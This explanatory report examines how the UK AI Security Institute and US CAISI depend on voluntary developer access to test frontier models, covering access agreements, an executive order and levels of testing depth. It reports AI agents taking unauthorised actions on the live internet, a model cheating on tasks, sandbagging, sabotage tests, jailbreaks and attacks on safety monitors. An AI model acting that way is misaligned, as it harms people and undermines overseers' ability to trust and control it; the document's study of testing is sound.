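# How government AI testing institutes depend on access that developers grant voluntarily

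## The institutes, the developers and the tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, where possible before public release. Neither body licenses models or has the power to ban them. Their access to a model before release depends mostly on the consent of the frontier developer that built it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

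A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the best models of its day. It can write, program and work through technical problems. A model stops being a frontier model once newer ones overtake it, so testers care a great deal about dates.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, compared AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. A car agency can buy its test car from a dealer, but an AI institute can buy access to a model only once it is on sale, and only with its safeguards switched on. These safeguards are trained refusals and separate filters, called classifiers, that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Institutes need no permission to test models with open weights,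 whose numerical parameters anyone may download. CAISI assessed one of these, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. But open models are less capable than the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Without developers' cooperation, an institute could still test open models and closed models already on sale, but it could not test the newest closed models before their release.

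### What happens in a test

An evaluation is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. The details vary, but a pre-release test of hacking ability runs roughly as follows.

The developer gives the institute access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. Customers may later get a different version. The model usually stays on the company's computers, and testers send it instructions over the network. For national security work, developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When a model refuses a request, testers learn about its safeguards but not what it could do without them.

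The testers then set up a closed practice network with a known weakness, give the model the tools a human attacker would have, and tell it to break in. AISI runs such tasks on Inspect, software it wrote and released for anyone to use. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through better prompts, better tools, more computing power or further training. A weak result after poor elicitation is hard to interpret, because the model may be capable of more than the testers got it to show.

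Each task needs more than one attempt because models succeed on some tries and fail on others. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. More runs narrow the range but take more time and computing power. The testers compare the final rate with the results of earlier models and, where they have them, of human experts. A separate kind of test leaves the safeguards on and measures how much effort it takes to get round them.

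Findings go first to the developer, ideally early enough for its engineers to fix weaknesses before release. The developer may describe the test in its system card, the document in which it reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In the UK, findings also go to national security partners, and the National Cyber Security Centre works closely with AISI on cyber threats, according to the government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025). The AISI director's job includes advising ministers. In the US, evaluators from several agencies may take part in a CAISI test and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The developer decides whether to release the model, without sign-off from either government.

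### How testing by consent began

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. Independent experts were to do some of this testing. The companies did not promise access to any government body, and the American institute did not yet exist. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

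Governments became involved in testing AI models at the Bletchley Park summit in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed there placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on developers, to be met partly through testing. A more practical text, the British chair's statement, came from a smaller meeting of governments and companies on the second day. According to the statement, both had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. The statement was a summary rather than a contract, and it did not specify how early a government should get a model or how much of it testers should see.

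Sixteen companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most detailed of the three texts, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. When the companies assess a model's risks, they should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The text gives independent third parties, "their home governments" and other bodies those governments deem appropriate as examples of outside evaluators. The companies also undertook to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk, and to share details that are too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, again as appropriate.

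A company can honour all of those sentences without giving any government access to an unreleased model. A footnote defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft is the United States. For these companies, AISI fits best under the other bodies that the American government deems appropriate. The list is only illustrative, and nobody at the time seems to have read it as giving Washington a veto. Still, the Seoul text gave Britain no claim of its own to access American models.

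AISI started work between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In March 2024 the British government claimed the world's first government evaluations of frontier models before and after release, in its announcement *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. The following month the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share model access, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. CAISI's predecessor reached its first agreements with individual companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

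### Why governments asked instead of ordering

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave the reasoning in a speech a week before the Bletchley summit. He argued that companies should not be left to check their own work, but that the state should not rush to regulate either, because it could hardly write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Voluntary testing addresses both concerns, because it provides an outside check quickly and produces the knowledge that a later law would need. In the same spirit, the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), quotes Alan Turing's remark that "we can only see a short distance ahead".

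Britain had another reason to rely on voluntary access, though ministers had less cause to publicise it. Most of the developers it wanted to examine were American. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would have been harder to enforce access to a checkpoint on a server in California months before any sale.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the very largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the US government, but it gave officials no right to run tests themselves. President Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office in January 2025.

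The main benefit to governments is early warning. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, officials would like to know before attackers can use it. Close relations with developers also show officials things they couldn't learn by buying a subscription. The AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches" and a part in the companies' safety decisions. CAISI's agreements also serve a more strategic interest. According to NIST, they are meant partly to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and the state of international competition.

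The company gets expert testing that it does not have to staff, and it may also benefit from secret government knowledge. A developer worried that its model could help someone build a chemical weapon or break into a power grid cannot easily write the decisive test questions, because the people who know the answers work for governments and may not share them. Officials with clearances can write the questions, run the tests and tell the company what to fix. NIST says its agreements support testing in classified environments, and AISI works with Britain's defence science agencies.

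Government testing also gives developers credibility, because a government test reported in a system card is better evidence than the developer's own word. OpenAI seems to value the arrangement. ABC News reported that by August 2026 the company had asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI. The request alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was motivated more by a sincere wish for competent testers or by a preference for a friendly tester over a regulator.

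An institute's tests are credible only while outsiders believe it is independent, yet it must also stay on good terms with the companies it tests. The duties in the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertisement of June 2026 included engaging developers by "securing cooperation while maintaining independence and public trust". Securing cooperation would not normally appear in a car-safety inspector's job description.

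### AISI

The British government set up AISI, as the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that the technology investor Ian Hogarth had led since that summer, and Hogarth still chairs the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse. DSIT said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the changes "the logical next step", in a statement carried in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The institute's work seems to have narrowed less than its new name suggests. In mid-2026 its research still covered whether models behave as intended, how people could control models that do not, and how AI might manipulate its users, as well as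 cyber attacks.

AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, formerly led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. A director and a chief research officer run the institute as equals. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded the founding director, Oliver Ilott, on an interim basis (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to establish the institute, became director in August 2026 (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

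When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished DSIT, AISI's parent department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. That could bring AISI's warnings closer to the prime minister. But Hogarth, quoted in Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

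AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, published in October 2025, lists £240 million for the institute over the spending period that ends in 2029/30, or about £60 million a year if spread evenly over four years. On 24 October 2026, ministers announced an additional £120 million, two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, gives no period for the money, so it is unclear how far the annual budget will rise.

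### CAISI

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as saying of earlier rules, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The name changed again in autumn 2026, after Trump directed the government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", an order described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The institute is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its published assessments still use the abbreviation CAISI.

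The centre's remit is narrower than AISI's, and some of its aims are different. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also examines foreign models for back doors and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The same small office therefore tests the industry's models and, in some settings, advocates for the industry.

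CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That ratio looks right for a British budget of £60 million, or about $80 million at mid-2026 exchange rates, but the comparison appears to leave out the £120 million announced two weeks earlier. CAISI had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were unreleased at the time.

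Its leadership has been less steady. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lost the post after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites Washington Post reporting that the White House had realised he used to work there. Experience at a frontier developer, or at least at Anthropic, was apparently disqualifying in Washington, whereas AISI advertises such experience on its website. Burns's successor, the former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official indicated everyone had understood the appointment as interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been acting head of CAISI since then.

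Control of CAISI may also be shifting. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by early November the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. Until it does, a commerce secretary can change the centre's name and mission by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025.

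## What the access agreements bind companies to

Nearly everything that AISI and CAISI learn about a closed model before its release comes from voluntary access. This means access to the model, or to information about it, that the developer has no legal duty to give and can later withdraw. A developer may share a model because it values expert testers or because it fears how the government might react if it refused, but the access is voluntary in both cases as long as no law requires it.

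The American agreements behind this access are unpublished, and the British texts that are public have little to do with testing. The available information suggests that the agreements set expectations about how the two sides will work together but create few, if any, duties that a court would enforce.

### Testing without the developer's consent

An institute that buys access like any other customer has to accept the seller's terms of use. The large developers forbid customers to seek help with weapons or breaking into computer systems, so a tester who checks whether a model gives such help risks losing the account. A company can exempt a tester from those rules, but the tester then still depends on the company's consent.

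An institute hardly depends on the developer when a model's weights are public. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek had no say over whether CAISI published the results. An institute that holds the weights can also retrain the model, remove its refusals, and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same version. But it learns little from the weights about how the company trained the model or watches for misuse.

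The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials a legal power to test. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has demanded from the developer are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying with the Act. It may also do so when investigating risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, or through other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

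Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

AISI and CAISI have no power comparable to the European Commission's, but that power mostly applies late. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market, and an evaluation would normally follow a dispute over documents or a warning from the scientists. The Commission therefore has a much stronger claim to a model that Europeans can already use than to an unreleased checkpoint.

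Three American bills under discussion in December 2026 would make evaluation compulsory and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organisations.

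### The known agreements

| Agreement | Is the text public? | Legal form | Which models, and when | Confidentiality, publication, liability, termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and with Anthropic (August 2024, since renegotiated) | No | Memoranda of understanding | "Major new models", before and after release, in the 2024 version | Undisclosed |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | No | Undisclosed | Models before and after public release; no list or minimum period disclosed | Undisclosed |
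| UK with Anthropic (February 2025) | Yes | Non-binding memorandum | No models or dates specified | No detailed terms for testing |
| UK with OpenAI (July 2025) | Yes | Non-binding memorandum | No models or dates specified | No detailed terms for testing |
| UK with Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Yes, for the government's memorandum | Non-binding memorandum, with a research partnership | Access to models for research; no schedule | No detailed terms for testing |
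| UK with Microsoft | Apparently not | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The two oldest American agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do but usually don't create enforceable duties. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as "non-legally binding". Neither text is public, so outsiders cannot check whether particular clauses, such as those on confidentiality, have more legal force than the rest.

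Most of what is known about the agreements' contents comes from NIST's announcement of 29 August 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. According to NIST, each memorandum established "the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their release. Both phrases give companies considerable discretion. A framework may only set out how access works, without guaranteeing it every time. NIST also did not define a major new model. A new generation would presumably count, but it is unclear whether intermediate versions would, and even a seemingly modest update can make a model significantly more capable.

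The announcement set no minimum testing period, so under NIST's wording, a company that handed over a model the day before releasing it would have provided access before release. The institute and the companies also agreed to research together how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published blog posts on security improvements they made after joint work by CAISI and AISI. So the terms evidently allow a company to describe government findings, at least when it has already fixed the problem. It is unknown whether CAISI may publish findings that a company dislikes. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, the 2024 agreements did not provide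 for public transparency on testing and evaluation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since renegotiated their terms with the government. NIST disclosed this in one sentence of its May 2026 announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, saying that the older agreements now reflect the commerce secretary's directives to CAISI and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* referred to "updated MOUs", so the agreements still seem to be memoranda of understanding. NIST did not explain what else had changed, or whether the agreements still included the phrase "major new models". The most likely change is a narrower focus on national security, since the administration had directed CAISI to focus on it.

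NIST called the three newer documents "agreements" and did not specify their legal form. They "enable" CAISI to evaluate models before public release, and they cover assessment after deployment and targeted research. A company could sign an agreement that enables testing and then provide no models. The parties also drafted the agreements to be flexible, so that they could respond quickly to advances in AI. A fixed list of models would soon be out of date, but looser wording makes it harder to show that a company has broken an agreement.

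The absence of public terms on liability matters more than it did in 2024. In July 2026, many AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human instructions, got into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without authorisation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the incident as part of a wave of autonomous breaches. If a model did something similar during a government test, perhaps with its safeguards removed at the government's request, no public American term would settle whether the developer or the tester was liable for the damage.

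The five companies also do not make up the whole industry. Meta, for one, appears in neither of NIST's announcements.

Britain has published more than the United States, but the texts deal with testing only in passing. Its February 2025 memorandum with Anthropic is mostly about using AI in public services and the economy. The July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covers many of the same subjects, along with data centres and other infrastructure. It also provides for sharing more technical information with AISI, to help the government better understand AI's capabilities and security risks. Neither memorandum sets a date by which AISI should receive a model.

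The arrangement with Google DeepMind is closer to the institute's daily work. The company announced a research partnership with AISI in December 2025, alongside a broader memorandum with the government. The company says the partnership includes access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, as well as joint publications. One research topic is how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. However, access for a research project may come at a different time from access for a pre-release test, and it may involve an older model. No text of AISI's partnership with Microsoft seems to be public.

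AISI's access never came from these memoranda. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to a June 2024 Anthropic post quoted by MeriTalk. That was about eight months before Britain and Anthropic signed their memorandum, and two months before Anthropic signed with the Americans. AISI and the developers presumably have working documents for each test that set out who may log in and what they may disclose. If so, those documents matter more to testers than anything the British government has published.

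### The executive order and the unpublished framework

President Trump created a second American channel for testing by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federal Register published the full order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

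Trump gave officials 60 days to produce a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark of how good models are at advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will also get early access. The partners are meant to include organisations that help secure critical infrastructure.

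The government's access lasts "up to 30 days", so a company that offered two days would still be within the framework. The period ends when the model goes to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. CBS News described the window as 30 days before release, which is easy to misread as 30 days before a public launch. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone in December, the government could have it from 1 September, three months before the public but only 30 days before the banks.

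The order is more explicit about confidentiality than anything published about CAISI's agreements. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These terms protect the company from the government, and the order has no matching provision for telling the public what the testers found. Trump also ruled out reading this part of the order as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval before release.

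Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to see it early. The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. American developers may therefore face two sets of government testers, and it is unclear how the two channels relate to each other.

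The Congressional Research Service said the framework could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for hackers. Companies that take part could get closer help from defence agencies, but they could also face more probing questions about how they built a model and what their own testers found.

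The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, instead objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances check the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. She argues that these centres have no stake in the result because they do not depend on developers for money. Their checks would take up part of a window that may last only 30 days, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

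Officials finished the framework around the 1 August deadline. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed this but gave no details, and planned to discuss the framework with companies at a meeting the following day. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

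The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had written to the White House asking for its release. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered and who had access to it among the questions outsiders could not answer. No public version seems to have appeared by early December.

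At least one developer has used the process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called it "productive". CBS News pointed out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose whether they took part. Altman's remark is therefore evidence that a review happened, but not of how long the testers had or whether they asked for changes.

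Some observers doubt that the process is voluntary in practice. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) that officials had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. Conner's title nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. If they are right, a developer's consent to testing in America is less voluntary than it was in 2024, though testers have gained no new legal rights.

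On 29 September, leading companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts, they agreed to run internal controls on their models, have internal teams check those controls, bring in third-party auditors, and have an independent committee of the board review the results. Government testing is not among the four measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to "aim" for a board committee meeting by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired by a company may see more than CAISI does, but the company can limit the auditor's access or replace it.

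### Institutes in other countries

Much less is public about pre-release access elsewhere. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and Australia all have AI safety institutes or equivalent bodies, but no published agreement seems to commit a developer to giving any of them access to a particular model before release.

Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025 and one with the Australian government in 2026. The Australian memorandum provides for joint evaluations and for sharing findings about new models. Neither Anthropic nor either government has published a timetable for access under these memoranda. For Canada, Singapore and South Korea, the public record shows cooperation on testing methods but no confirmed right to early models. France's institute, INESIA, coordinates existing public bodies. The European Commission, not INESIA, has the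 power to demand a model under the EU's AI Act.

The institutes have also tested models together, starting in late 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that any of them could have downloaded. This was a sensible choice for comparing methods, since every team could run the same model, but the exercise doesn't show who can get access to a closed one.

Private arrangements may exist, but the American framework could make them harder to maintain, because Conner leaves open whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer unsure of the answer would have a good reason to delay giving the Japanese or Australian government access.

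### If a company ignored the access clause

If a developer with an American agreement released a new flagship model without first showing it to CAISI, the clause on access to major new models would seem to apply.

CAISI would first have to show that the company had broken its commitment. The company could argue that the model was an update to an existing one, or that a brief look at an earlier checkpoint had been enough. The full text might settle the argument, but only the parties can read it. If the memoranda are non-binding, as Jackson described them, and the renegotiation did not change that, CAISI would have no contract to enforce in court. The executive order does not require developers to hand over a model either.

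The centre also cannot fine the company or stop the release. It could test the released model as a paying customer, or refuse further help, including the classified tests that a developer cannot easily get elsewhere. Refusing help would hurt the company somewhat, but it would leave the government knowing even less about the company's next model.

CAISI is badly placed to embarrass companies into cooperating, as a body without legal powers sometimes can. It had stopped publishing its research by November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and its confidentiality terms may stop it from revealing that a company refused a test. An outsider might notice only that the system card did not mention CAISI, which could mean that the company refused, that CAISI was short of staff, or that both sides had agreed to keep a test quiet.

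The White House could do much more, but with tools unrelated to the agreements. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably use such controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. A developer thinking of skipping a test would probably worry more about that remark than about its memorandum.

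The threat may persuade companies to give testers their models, but it is a poor way to enforce the terms of an agreement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that no agency has clear responsibility for judging whether companies keep their commitments, and that no threshold defines failure. Officials could therefore punish a company that had honoured its agreement and overlook one that had broken it. Cato is generally hostile to regulation, but people who want much stricter testing have just as much reason to object.

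Congress could attach a fixed consequence to refusing access. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, developers would have to give the NSA access before a covered model's first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30, and release would generally depend on the company carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the company could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Access would no longer depend on the company's goodwill, but testers would need enough staff to finish on time.

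AISI would have fewer options than CAISI if the same developer ignored it. Its published memoranda are non-binding and set no deadlines, and most of the companies are outside Britain. The institute could warn ministers, test the model once it was on sale and, if its confidentiality terms allowed, announce that it had not seen the model beforehand. Beyond that, it could only rely on the company wanting its help with the next model.

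## How deeply institutes can examine a model

Two institutes can both say they tested a model before its release, even if one typed questions into a chat window and the other spent three months working with the company's engineers. They differ in depth of access, meaning how much of a model, its safeguards and its documentation a tester may see, use or alter.

Governments and developers have no agreed scale for depth of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses three levels taken from Jacob Charnock and colleagues. Black-box access lets a tester send requests and see the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights.

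The middle level groups together a model's full reasoning, permission to train the model further and the developer's own test results, although a company might readily share one of these and never the others. A seven-level scale separates them. It runs roughly from shallow to deep, but a tester can have one of the deeper kinds of access without all the shallower ones. AISI, for example, has seen companies' internal documents but has not, as far as anyone has announced, held the weights of their closed models.

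### From the public product to the company's files

At the shallowest level, the tester uses the public product as any customer would. This shows what customers can get on the day of the test with every safeguard in place, which is enough for some purposes. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its staff, for example, has little need to know how an unreleased version behaves without filters. But the company can change the product overnight, and usage caps allow the tester only a small number of attempts.

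A private interface with higher usage limits lets testers run a task hundreds of times automatically, so they can measure how often a model behaves in a particular way. They can also connect the model to their own tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times across seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. A tester limited to a handful of runs could easily have missed this behaviour.

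With safeguards reduced or off, testers can measure what the model is able to do, including what its safeguards would normally block. "Safeguards off" can mean two things. A company can switch off the classifiers that screen requests and answers but leave the model's trained refusals in place, in which case a low score may still partly reflect refusals. Or it can supply what developers call a "helpful-only" or "railfree" model. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a private organisation that tests models for biological risks, defines this as a model with no system-level guardrails and no learned refusals. CAISI often tests models with safeguards reduced or off, but NIST did not say how often developers had removed them completely.

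Testing in classified settings lets CAISI ask a model a wider range of questions, though it does not necessarily give testers more access to the model itself. Officials can ask a model questions based on secret weapons knowledge only where both the questions and the answers stay secret, which rules out an ordinary connection to a company's servers. NIST did not explain in its May 2026 announcement whether companies install a copy of the model on government computers or run it themselves in an approved facility. Installing a copy would put the weights on government premises, even if testers were not allowed to inspect them.

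The next level is the model's full written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and customers may see only a summary. The full text helps testers work out how the model reached its answer, and whether it noticed that it was being tested or planned something the answer does not mention. In 2025 AISI tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Its testers could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. They could detect a hidden plan in GPT-5 only from its actions, so finding no sabotage by GPT-5 was somewhat weaker evidence than finding none by the other models.

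OpenAI has since shown full reasoning to at least one outside tester. METR (2026), a private organisation that measures what AI models can do, received it for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning was probably useful, because METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software, and a tester who sees only finished work can easily count a cheat as a success. But reasoning is imperfect evidence, since a model's written steps may leave out things that affected its answer.

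Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further, can examine what it could do if someone adapted it to a particular purpose. The company can allow this without handing over the weights by running the training on its own machines, using examples the testers send in. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, already included fine-tuning among the institute's elicitation methods. Fine-tuning is especially useful against sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it could. If a model fails a task but does well after training on a handful of examples, it may well have had the ability from the start.

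Testers with access to a model's weights and internal activations, the intermediate values it computes, can study processes that never appear in its written output. They can look for an internal pattern that occurs when the model is in a test, then check whether the same pattern occurs when its written reasoning does not mention a test. They can also calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the output, which finds successful attacks faster than trial and error. UK AISI introduced its own research in this area, called "white box control", in July 2025, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Institutes can do such research on open models, but neither AISI nor CAISI seems to have said publicly that a developer gave it the weights of a closed frontier model.

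The last level is access to documents, logs and staff, which lets an institute examine the company as well as the model. The institute can ask how the safeguards work, which weaknesses the company already knew about, and whether the company did what it claims to have done. Even full access to the model would not show whether the company's own monitoring had been running the previous month. In July 2026 AISI described early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, which customers never see.

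The weakness of documents and interviews is that the company supplies them. METR, for example, received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Such answers are only the company's claims until someone checks them against logs or other records.

### The safeguard collaborations of 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with the two institutes. These posts are the fullest public descriptions of deep government access.

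OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how AISI had been attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May of that year. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It also let the testers read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, separate models that check conversations for misuse. It stopped its usual practice of banning accounts that attack the system and switched off individual safeguards on request.

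Being able to switch off one safeguard at a time was probably more useful to the testers than it sounds. A dangerous request has to get past several safeguards, including the model's own refusals, the monitors and the threat of a ban. When an attack fails with all of them on, the tester doesn't know which one stopped it or whether the others would have stopped it too. With one switched off, the tester can see how the others perform.

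In repeated rounds, AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it. The two met roughly every week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies and further training of its classifiers.

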